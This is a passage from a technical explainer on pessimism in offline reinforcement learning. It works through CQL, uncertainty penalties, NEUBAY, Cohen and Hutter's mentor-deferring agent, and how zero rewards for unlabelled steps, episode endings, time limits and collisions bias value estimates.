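A one-step example shows the difference. Two actions both pay 1, and the first makes up 80% of the data and the second 20%. The policy chooses each half the time. In the version of CQL that the theorem covers, the policy's own probabilities π replace the exponential shares, and the lowest loss is at

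Q(a) = 1 − α [ π(a) / data share(a) − 1 ]

With α = 0.1, the first action's value is 1.04, which is too high, and the second's is 0.85. The policy's value is their average, 0.94, which is below 1. If we drop the term that raises the values of recorded actions, the two values become 0.94 and 0.75. Neither is then an overestimate, but the policy's value falls to 0.84. Kumar and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee because keeping the term makes the estimate of the policy's value more accurate.

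The required α shrinks as the data grow, because sampling errors become smaller. To simplify the derivation, the theorem assumes that every action has some chance of occurring in each recorded state. If an action never occurs, its data share is zero and the formula above has no finite answer. The policy also changes during training, and a further theorem requires it to change slowly.

In experiments on three tasks, CQL's estimates were below the returns its policies earned, while the comparison methods tended to overestimate. CQL's advantage was largest where the data came from several policies or where the system had to combine parts of different episodes. In large mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, it scored about 15 on a scale where an expert scores 100, and the five earlier methods scored 0. With 1% of the recorded experience from the Atari game *Q\*bert*, it scored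 14,012 points, compared with 384 for the best alternative. But imitation did better on one dataset for a robot hand that turns a pen, scoring 56.9 compared with 40.3 for the better of two CQL versions.

The weight α is hard to set, because a low α leaves overestimates in place and a high α undervalues even good actions. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this problem by relying less on guessed values. It computes each target from several consecutive recorded steps, which is equivalent to estimating the value of a mixed policy that follows the recorded behaviour with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise.

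In the ten-action example, λ = 0.5 halves the bias from 13.9 to 6.9 before any penalty, because the inflated maximum makes up only half of each target. A mild penalty can then correct the remaining bias. Kim and Oh report good results over a wide range of α, and they prove that the mixed policy does at least as well as the recorded behaviour. However, the values are those of the mixed policy, so a high λ keeps them close to the recorded behaviour's values even when that behaviour is poor.

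### MOPO and EDAC

CQL's penalty depends on how often an action occurs in the data, but it does not measure how uncertain the estimate is. Other methods estimate the uncertainty and subtract it. MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a model of the environment from the data and trains a policy on simulated steps. It subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each reward that the model predicts:

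r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − c · U(s, a)

Researchers often estimate *epistemic uncertainty*, the kind that more data would remove, by training several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and measuring how much their predictions differ. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) use the standard deviation of these predictions as U in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. When they trained the networks on data from only one arm of a two-armed slot machine, U was about ten times larger for the other arm.

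Suppose the recorded arm has a predicted reward of 0.5 and a U of 0.03, while the untried arm has a predicted reward of 0.7 and a U of 0.3. With c = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 0.485 and 0.55, so the system chooses the untried arm. With c = 1, they are 0.47 and 0.40, so it chooses the recorded arm. The choice switches at about c = 0.74. The designer's choice of c therefore determines how much higher an untried action's predicted reward must be for the system to choose it.

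EDAC (An et al., 2021) applies a similar idea to Q-values. It trains many Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for each action. If ten networks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 below the truth, the same amount that the maximum over ten actions added. Taking the maximum of these lowest estimates over ten actions gives a result about 0.7 too low. Bootstrapping also accumulates this error, and with γ = 0.9 it leaves the estimates about 6.4 too low.

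However, networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the lowest of ten estimates is only 0.49 below the average, and all ten may be too high. Kumar and colleagues had found that taking the lowest estimate from an ordinary group of networks could still leave overestimates. EDAC therefore adds a training term that makes the networks' estimates differ in how they respond to a change in action. The networks then disagree more about untried actions, so fewer of them are needed.

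Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the two Q-networks that many offline methods already have. They take the mean of the two estimates and subtract β times half the difference between them. With β = 1, which they use throughout, the result is the lower of the two estimates. During training, their method shifts each action the policy proposes slightly in the direction that raises this lower estimate, and uses the shifted action in the update. This steers the updates away from actions on which the networks disagree, but the two networks can easily agree on a wrong value.

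Simulating steps with a model can also reduce the bias without any penalty. If a target sums the rewards of H simulated steps and then adds a Q-value, the Q-value has weight γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.99 for one step, 0.53 for 64 steps and 0.006 for 512. Ni and colleagues use simulations of this length and find that short ones lead to severe overestimation when there is no penalty. Earlier methods kept simulations short because a model's errors build up from step to step. To limit these errors, Ni and colleagues stop a simulation when the networks disagree too much. The uncertainty estimate therefore limits how far the model is trusted and does not change any action's value.

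### Pessimistic value iteration

The theory behind uncertainty penalties is clearest in *pessimistic value iteration*, an algorithm by Jin, Yang and Wang. It applies to tasks that last H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a). It clips the result to between 0 and the number of steps remaining. The policy takes the action with the highest result, which becomes the state's value when the algorithm calculates the step before.

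The penalty has to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once, with high probability. The shortfall compared with the best policy is then at most

2 · Σₕ E_{π*} [ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

where π* is the best policy and the sum runs over the steps h = 1 to H. The penalties ensure that the learned policy is worth at least its estimate, and this estimate is at least as high as the one for the best policy, because the algorithm chose the highest. At each step, the best policy's own estimate can be too low by at most the penalty plus an error of the same size, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

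The bound depends only on Γ at the states and actions that the best policy visits. If Γ is 0.05 at each of ten steps along its path, the learned policy loses at most 1 point, however little data there is about everything else. Other actions can have very large errors, but their penalties are at least as large.

For a table, a suitable penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded tries. Methods such as UCB-H add a term of this form as an exploration bonus, whereas here it is subtracted. In the earlier example, where nine actions had 100 tries each and the tenth had one, a penalty of 2/√n subtracts 0.2 from the value of each of the nine and 2 from the value of the tenth. The tenth then has the highest value in about 3% of datasets instead of 44%.

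Jin, Yang and Wang also give a penalty for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features φ(s, a):

Γ(s, a) = β · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

The matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all recorded pairs at that step, plus the identity matrix. The penalty is small if the data contain many pairs with similar features, even if this exact pair never occurred. If the data cover the best policy's path well, the bound on the loss halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

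*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) reduces the tabular penalty by using the observed variation in outcomes. If an action has always had the same result, its main penalty disappears, leaving a smaller one proportional to 1/n. In a deterministic environment, quadrupling the data therefore reduces the bound to a quarter of its size instead of half.

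### Coverage

Jin, Yang and Wang's bound holds for any dataset recorded in the same environment, but is useful only if the penalties along the best policy's path are small. Yin and Wang's sharper bound also requires the data-collecting policy to have some chance of reaching every state-action pair that one of the best policies visits. They call this arguably the weakest condition for accurately learning the best achievable value. Older theories required the data to cover the states and actions of every possible policy.

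A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data-collecting policy does. If the best policy visits a pair in half of its episodes and the data contain it in one episode out of 20, the ratio for that pair is 10, and the system needs correspondingly more data. If the pair never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite. Steier concludes that reliable improvement is impossible in that case without further assumptions, however simple the environment is.

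### Absent pairs and the minimum reward

Restricting the maximum to recorded actions has the same effect as giving the worst possible value to every state-action pair absent from the data. If the lowest possible reward is Rmin, the lowest possible return is Vmin = Rmin/(1 − γ). When ordinary tabular Q-learning runs on a fixed dataset with every value initialized to Vmin, an absent pair keeps that value, as if it led to the lowest reward at every later step.

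A recorded pair has a value of at least Vmin, because its reward is at least Rmin and the value of the next state is at least Vmin. An absent pair therefore can't raise the maximum in any state that has a recorded action. The maximum over all actions equals the maximum over recorded ones, so both methods learn the same values for recorded pairs. Their policies are also the same, except possibly in states where a recorded action is worth only Vmin.

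The initial value of an untried action has to be the lowest possible return, Vmin, which is −10 when rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9. If the table starts at 0 instead and the best recorded action in a state is worth −5, the system will choose an untried action.

As κ approaches 1, tabular IQL approaches the same solution, because V approaches the highest value among recorded actions. CQL is less strict, because its network may value an untried action above the minimum, or even above a recorded action. BCQ comes close to the strict version if its generative model proposes only actions like those in the data. None of these methods needs evidence that untried actions are bad. Any value that ranks them below every recorded action would lead to the same choices.

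Yin and Wang apply this idea to data that don't cover any best policy. In their altered problem, every state-action pair missing from the data gives a reward of 0, the minimum in their setting, and leads to an extra state that gives 0 until the episode ends. This state is the opposite of R-MAX's imaginary one and keeps the system away from unknown pairs.

The altered problem also shows how much reward can be lost when data is missing. Yin and Wang's bound on the loss includes the expected number of steps that the best policy would spend in the extra state. If the best policy in a ten-step task always takes an unrecorded action at the third step, it would lose the rewards of steps three to ten, so this part of the bound is 8. Recording more episodes with the policy that collected the data doesn't reduce it. Yin and Wang give the example of a clumsy doctor who uses only one treatment. More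 records from that doctor's patients cannot show that another treatment would have been better.

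## What pessimism costs and what it prevents

A pessimistic policy learned from the clumsy doctor's records never tries a different treatment, even once the policy is in use and could learn from the results. Trying one on a few patients could show whether it works better than the doctor's.

### One recorded arm

Ni and colleagues measure this loss of reward with their two-armed slot machine. Arm A pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The training data contain 1,000 pulls of A and none of B. After training, each agent plays episodes of 100 pulls on five machines, whose B arms pay off with probabilities of 0.01, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.99.

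An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulled arm A, regardless of the reward B would have given. An agent without a penalty tried B for a while, then kept to whichever arm had given more reward. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when B was worse and clearly more when B was better.

The agent loses little by testing B here because it can stop. If B gives a reward with a probability of 0.01, pulling it ten times loses the agent about 5 points compared with pulling A. If the probability is 0.99, the agent gains about 49 points over the episode.

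### Worst case and average case

The two agents pursue different objectives. Let J(π, m) be the expected return of policy π if model m describes the world correctly. The pessimistic objective is

max_π min_m J(π, m)

where m ranges over all the models that are compatible with the data. The alternative, which Ni and colleagues call Bayesian, is

max_π E_m [ J(π, m) ]

where the average weights each model by its probability given the data.

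In one of the compatible models, B never gives a reward, and every pull of it lowers the return. The worst-case policy therefore never pulls B, however unlikely that model is.

Whether testing B raises the agent's average score depends on how likely B is to be the better arm. Suppose B yields a point either 80% or 20% of the time. An agent that pulls B ten times and then keeps the better arm earns about 80 points in the good case and 47 in the bad one, ignoring the small chance that ten pulls mislead it. Always pulling A earns 50. Testing B is therefore worthwhile if the good case has a probability of at least 9%, even though at 9% B would yield a point only about 25% of the time on average. The agent needs a memory to benefit, because its later pulls have to depend on its earlier results.

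Averaging also relies on a default value, because the data contain nothing about B and the agent must use the probabilities it started with, its *prior*. If the prior gives the good case less than about 1%, even one pull of B isn't worthwhile, and the averaging agent ignores B just as the pessimistic one does. Ni and colleagues prove that averaging beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin on a slot machine they construct, but the proof assumes that the prior gives the true machine some probability.

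In practice nobody writes this prior down. Ni and colleagues treat each network in their group as a possible world. For the slot machine, each network has one input per arm, set to 1 if the agent pulls that arm and 0 otherwise. The input for B is always 0 in the data, so training on the recorded rewards never changes the weights attached to it. The spread of the predictions for B therefore depends partly on the size of the random starting weights. Designers usually choose that size to make training work well, not to express a belief about B.

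### NEUBAY on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, builds on this idea. It learns 100 models of the environment and uses them to simulate steps for training a policy that has memory. They tested it on 33 datasets for simulated robots. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method that learns a model |
|---|---|---|---|
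| D4RL locomotion (running, hopping, walking) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (a robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY performs close to the best pessimistic method on the D4RL locomotion tasks but far behind it on AntMaze. It set a new record on seven datasets, though only three of these leads were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the real environment. This is common in the field, but it is impossible when only a fixed dataset is available.

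The slot machine example suggests that averaging works best where the recorded behaviour was poor. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, which came mostly from random or weak policies. It was also among the best on 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately varied behaviour, but on only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets with little variety. That last result does not fit the slot machine example, where the data have no variety at all. One likely reason is that a model of the slot machine has to estimate only one number for B, whereas a model of a walking robot has to predict a long chain of movements.

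Another test casts doubt on how much of NEUBAY's success comes from learning during use. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, its average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. They suggest that a single observation is often enough on these benchmarks to tell which model applies. Memory mattered far more in the four mazes where NEUBAY had some success, and removing it there cut the average score from 43.2 to 1.3.

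A small group of networks represents the range of possible worlds poorly, and using 5 instead of 100 lowered the D4RL locomotion average to 65.9.

### Adding a penalty back

The compared methods differ in many ways, so the benchmark scores do not isolate the effect of pessimism. Ni and colleagues therefore added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. Like MOPO's, the penalty is the networks' disagreement multiplied by a weight λ, with the disagreement scaled to average 1 on recorded actions.

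| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, three tasks | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, four tasks | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A small penalty made little difference on D4RL locomotion, and a large one lowered scores on every benchmark, most of all where the data were poor. With a large penalty (λ = 5), the score of a walking robot trained on random movements fell from 34.1 to 0. The score of a hopping robot whose data included expert behaviour fell only from 114.8 to 110.1, because a robot that stays close to good data still performs well.

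The averages don't show some large gains. With data from a half-trained hopping robot, λ = 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. With random data for the same robot, λ = 0.04 raised it from 24.5 to 48.2, and with human demonstrations of turning a pen, λ = 1 raised it from 20.8 to 35.9. Each case needed a different λ, and the designers could not determine from the data which one to use.

In AntMaze, the robot receives a reward only at the goal, and in NEUBAY's failed runs it often stayed near the start or pushed against a wall. Adding a penalty made this worse, so the lack of one does not by itself explain NEUBAY's large deficit in the AntMaze row.

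### Why short simulations need pessimism

Earlier methods combined penalties with short simulations, usually of 1 to 20 steps. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that short simulations cause a separate problem.

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of numbered rooms, one room per step. The data cover rooms 1 to 10, and every simulation starts in one of those rooms and lasts five steps. The robot can reach room 15 only on the last step of a simulation that starts in room 10. It never acts from room 15, so training never updates that room's value. But the training target for moving from room 14 to room 15 uses that value. If the network overestimates it, the error spreads back along the corridor and the policy steers the robot toward room 15. Running more simulations of the same length doesn't help,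 because none of them can continue past room 15.

To separate this problem from errors in the model, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the exact simulator. This reduced the penalties for model uncertainty to zero, and the existing methods failed on most tasks. For a walking robot, the estimated values grew so large that rewards of around 100 million would have been needed to justify them, but the simulated rewards never exceeded 10. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been suppressing these inflated values, rather than correcting for model errors, as the methods' designers believed. The method they propose is still pessimistic, but it lowers the value estimates directly, so it also works when the model is perfect.

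NEUBAY relies on long simulations instead. It stops a simulation only when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data, which often allows several hundred steps. Layer normalisation in the models helps keep their predictions from diverging over that many steps. On one hopping dataset, the full method scored 110.6. The score fell to 3.8 with simulations fixed at 3 or 10 steps, and was 95.1 with 256 steps.

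When NEUBAY stops at an unfamiliar state, it uses the value network's estimate for that state. MOReL, an older method, also detects unfamiliar states by the networks' disagreement, but it treats them as dead ends with a large penalty. Ni and colleagues point out that this treatment is why MOReL could use simulations of up to 500 steps despite severe model errors.

### An agent that respects precedent

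In these benchmarks, a robot that falls over starts again in the next episode. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent for environments where it may never see the same state twice and a mistake can be permanent.

The agent starts with a prior over a very large set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history. It updates their probabilities as it learns. Before each action, it selects the most probable models, adding them in order until they hold more than a fraction β of the total probability. It then finds each policy's lowest expected return across these models and picks the policy for which that return is highest.

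β determines how improbable a bad outcome must be before the agent ignores it. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in all of them, while a new action is worth 0.9 in the two most probable models and 0 in the other two. With β = 0.8, the agent keeps only the two most probable models, so the new action's worst case is 0.9 and the agent takes it. With β = 0.95, the agent also keeps the third model, so the new action's worst case is 0 and the agent takes the familiar action.

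Such an agent would learn little by itself, so it can defer to a *mentor*, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step it samples one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value that policy would have in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 10% chance of deferring. It also defers whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of 0.

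Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor flips a fair coin. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, consider a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and predicts a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Until E happens, no observation can count against this model relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays among those the agent considers, and any action that brings about E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either finds something better or defers to the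 mentor. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time on its own is at most

(1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the prior probability of the model in which E ends all reward. The designers don't have to describe E or know that it is dangerous. They do need a set of models that includes the true world and can represent E, and they need a very high β. If w_E is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%.

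This applies the default value of zero for unrecorded actions to events of any kind. It blocks a medical breakthrough as readily as an explosion. If the mentor brings about E and the agent then receives any positive reward, that reward refutes the model that predicted zero, and this precedent removes the block.

This agent can run only with a very simple set of models. It has to calculate probabilities for a vast number of world-models and then plan through every possible future. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerated error of 0.01, the published algorithm looks 459 steps ahead. Even with two actions, two observations and three rewards, there are more than 10⁴⁹⁵ possible histories. The guarantee that the agent will match the mentor also sets no limit on how long that will take. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of these properties, but they don't test any.

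### A promising action and a dangerous one

In the slot machine example, suppose there is an 80% chance that arm B pays off 80% of the time and a 20% chance that it pays off 20% of the time. With its ten-pull test, the averaging agent earns about 73 points per 100 pulls, compared with 50 for always pulling A. Cohen and Hutter's agent with β = 0.95 considers both possibilities and won't pull B on its own. It can learn from the results if the mentor tries B, but if the mentor never does, it forgoes about 23 points per 100 pulls for as long as it plays. When a bad pull loses only half a point, this caution is hard to justify.

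Suppose that a new action gives a reward of 0.6 per step instead of 0.5, but one use in 1,000 permanently ends all reward. With γ = 0.99, the familiar action has a value of 50 and the new one 54.6. An averaging agent that knows these odds will take the new action, and it has an even chance of disaster within about 700 uses. Cohen and Hutter's agent would do the same if those odds were the same in every model it considers, because it is pessimistic about which model is true but takes the ordinary average within each one. If a disaster does more harm than the loss of future reward, the designers have to include that harm in the rewards, because neither objective otherwise accounts for it.

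The two agents differ when the odds are unknown. An averaging agent avoids the new action only if enough of its models predict the disaster, and networks trained on data without disasters have nothing to learn it from. If they all predict 0.6, the agent takes the action, and an uncertainty penalty doesn't help because the predictions are the same. Even 1,000 recorded uses of the action would have a 37% chance of containing no disaster. Cohen and Hutter's agent is safer because its set of models includes the disaster from the start, regardless of the data.

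That protection depends heavily on the mentor. In the theorem, an event consists of a history and the action just taken, not the action's result. So to cover a disaster that strikes one time in 1,000, the event E has to be taking the risky action. If the mentor takes that action once, it will almost certainly go well, but the theorem will no longer cover later uses of it. The mentor must therefore avoid such actions even though they are nearly always harmless.

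NEUBAY's results are limited evidence about this kind of danger, because Ni and colleagues gave their agents the exact rule for when an episode ends, such as when the robot falls. The agents therefore did not have to discover which states were fatal. The researchers recommend averaging where the agent can adapt during use, and suggest bringing back penalties where safety is critical.

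## Missing ratings treated as zero

A predicted reward of 0 deters Cohen and Hutter's agent only because 0 is the lowest reward it can receive. Programs often put a 0 where a rating is missing, and the effect of that 0 also depends on the other rewards. The 0 may be the reward of an unlabelled step, the value of an episode that has ended, or the weight of a feature the designer forgot.

### Zero labels for unlabelled data

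Suppose a company wants a robot to cut onions. It has a few recordings of that task labelled with rewards, and many unlabelled recordings of the robot picking up onions or cutting carrots. The company could train a network on the labelled recordings to predict the missing rewards. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took the simpler approach of giving every unlabelled step a reward of 0 and training on all the data with the pessimistic method CQL.

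Zero has to be the lowest reward in the task, so the designer may first have to shift the reward scale. If every step gives a reward of -1 and success gives 0, then without the shift each unlabelled step would look like a success.

When some records of an action carry its reward r and the others carry 0, the system learns an average of f · r, where f is the share of records with labels. This does no harm if f is the same everywhere. With labels on a tenth of the records, actions worth 1 and 0.5 appear to be worth 0.1 and 0.05, so the better one still ranks first. But if every record of the weaker action has a label and only a tenth of the better action's records do, the estimates are 0.5 for the weaker action and 0.1 for the better one, and the system chooses the weaker action.

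Yu and colleagues call the resulting loss *reward bias* and express it as

1/(1 − γ) · Σ [d_data(s, a) − d_π(s, a)] · (1 − f(s, a)) · r(s, a)

where d_data and d_π measure how often the data and the learned policy visit each state-action pair. A term is large if a rewarding pair is common in the data, has few labels, and the policy avoids it.

The extra records help by reducing sampling error. In the theorem's bound, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the reward bias by about 10 and the sampling error by about 100. Unlabelled data therefore help most in long tasks with few labels.

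### When the zeros helped

Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopping robot with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. The data came from an expert, a half-trained policy ("medium") or random movements. An expert scores about 100. The "selected zeros" column gives results for a refinement that keeps only some of the unlabelled steps.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | All zeros | Selected zeros | True rewards for all |
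|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Adding unlabelled data with zero rewards lowered the score in two of the seven cases, for different reasons. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, using the true rewards gave almost the same poor score, so wrong labels were not the cause. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the score was 38.9 with the true rewards and 9.9 with zeros, so the zeros caused the drop.

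In the last row, the policy learned to hop well even though the expert's steps all carry the lowest reward. CQL keeps a policy close to the actions in its data, and nearly all of these came from the expert. The labels did not reward the expert's actions more than others, so this success was due more to CQL's pessimism than to the zeros.

Giving unrated data a reward of zero usually works better than predicting its reward with a learned model. In a medium-sized maze with a reward only at the goal, a simulated four-legged robot scored 17.2 when trained on labelled data alone, 82.7 when unrated data was added with zero rewards, and 0 when it was added with predicted rewards. In a robot-arm benchmark with four tasks, the average success rate was 56% with zero rewards and 41% with predicted rewards. But on one of these tasks, closing a door, the success rate was 99% with predicted rewards and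 12% with zero rewards.

The zeros were often wrong. Yu and colleagues report that about 60% of the unlabelled data in their multi-task experiments succeeded at the task in question. They suggest that the direction of the errors matters, because training steers the policy towards steps whose learned reward is too high, while a label equal to the lowest possible reward cannot be too high.

Selecting the unlabelled steps reduces the reward bias. In theory, the distribution of the combined data that minimises it is proportional to

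√(d_L(s, a) · d_π(s, a))

where d_L is how often a pair occurs in the labelled data. This favours pairs that are common both in the labelled data and under the learned policy. These frequencies are hard to estimate, so in practice Yu and colleagues keep an unlabelled step only if its conservative Q-value exceeds a chosen percentile of the values in the labelled data. Selection beat labelled data alone in every row of the table, and it raised the average on the four robot-arm tasks from 56% to 71%.

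### The value of an ended episode

When an episode ends, no more rewards follow, so the usual convention gives the final state a value of 0. Suppose a robot can finish a task in ten steps and earn 5 extra points on the last one, give up after a single step, or carry on forever. With γ = 0.99, the returns depend on the reward for each step:

| Reward per step | Finish the task | Give up | Never end |
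|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5.0 | −1 | −100 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 14.1 | 1 | 100 |

The robot should give up in the first row, finish in the second and carry on forever in the third, although the rows differ only by a constant. This happens because the convention doesn't apply the constant to steps after the end. If it did, all three returns in a row would shift by the same amount, and finishing would always be best. Shifting rewards to make 0 the minimum, as zero labelling may require, can change the best policy in any task whose episodes end.

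### Endings in imitation learning

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in adversarial imitation learning, where a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the learner's. Its output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and the learner's reward increases with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive.

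In their example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. If the reward is −log(1 − D), with natural logarithms, these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 1.78 and the learner's path has a return of 2.44, so the learner gets a higher return by going back to state 1 than by copying the expert.

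A reward that is always positive can partly replace demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which gave a hopping robot a reward of 0.69 for every step until it fell. With no expert data, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score. The same reward formula failed completely on a robot arm that had to touch a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 demonstrations.

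Their repair, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), treats the time after an ending as one more state and lets the discriminator learn a reward for it. If that reward is r_end, the return from the last step becomes

r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r_end / (1 − γ)

In practice they let bootstrapping produce this sum because calculating it directly made training less stable. If the expert's episodes end and the learner's do not, the discriminator gives the ending a high reward. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

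However, DAC uses the same final state for every ending. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested DAC in small grid worlds where an episode can end in success or failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, but the agent should open the red one first. In DistShift, the episode ends at the goal or in lava. The table also includes an empty room where the only ending is the goal.

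| Method | Empty room | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rewards, −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative rewards, log D | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| DAC | 100% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign, log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

DAC's 26% in GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. With γ = 0.99, the reward for the final state counts 99 times, so it can outweigh the penalty for one wrong action just before the end.

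The formula in the last row can penalise each step that doesn't resemble the expert's, which can cancel the gain from going in circles. Jena and colleagues prove that it removes both biases if the discriminator always rewards the expert's action and penalises every other action equally. But early in training, a discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's actions from the expert's and gives mostly negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents trained with this formula then tend to end episodes early in tasks where they should survive. Jena and colleagues tested only tasks that the agent should finish, so their results do not settle whether the formula works without a learned reward for the ending.

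### Time limits

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps to give the agent more varied starting points. A robot may still be hopping when this happens, so it would be wrong to give the state it has reached a value of 0. If each step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, a robot that can hop forever is always in a state with a value of 100. If the program treats the time limit as an ending, the last step's target is 1. The same posture in the middle of an episode has a target near 100, so the network learns a value in between.

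Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend bootstrapping past the limit:

target = r if the task really ended, and r + γV(s′) otherwise, including at a time limit

One example is a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and episodes stop after three steps. An ordinary Q-learner went to the nearer goal. With the corrected target, it learned to go to the better goal from anywhere, even though no training episode was long enough for the longer trips. A hopping robot trained this way on episodes of 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps.

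If the time limit is part of the task, 0 is the right value for the state reached at the limit, but the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues gave a hopping robot the remaining time as an input and rewarded it for the distance it covered before the limit. It learned to throw itself forward in the last moments, because falling then no longer reduced its total reward.

### Collisions that do not end the task

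A small car can often back away from a wall and drive on, so a crash isn't always a real ending, though it looks more like one than a time limit does. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained one-tenth-scale cars to drive fast on slippery tracks. After each collision, a separate controller returned the car to a position from which it could continue. The reward was the car's speed minus a penalty for collisions.

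The standard method would treat the collision as an ending and give 0 to everything after it. Since driving on has a positive value, this adds a second penalty that nobody chose, which Honda and colleagues call the *hidden collision penalty*. It is most inaccurate for cars that recover quickly, because they lose the least driving time. ReBound uses the target

r + γᴸ V(s′)

where s′ is the state after recovery and L is the number of steps until the car resumes normal driving. Recovery took 38 steps on average, or about two seconds. With γ = 0.99, a collision therefore costs about a third of the value of driving on, instead of all of it.

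Another existing method bootstraps from the state after recovery but discounts it by only one step, as if recovery took no time, so it overvalues actions that lead to collisions. The table gives average returns in simulation and, in brackets, the share of test drives that ended in a collision.

| Value after a collision | LabTrack | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 52.9 (70%) | 136.3 (87%) | 161.9 (73%) |
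| Immediate recovery | 11.1 (100%) | 84.5 (100%) | 52.7 (100%) |
| ReBound | 139.7 (3%) | 234.8 (30%) | 220.7 (33%) |
| ReBound without reward centring | 47.4 (50%) | 130.6 (97%) | 83.9 (93%) |

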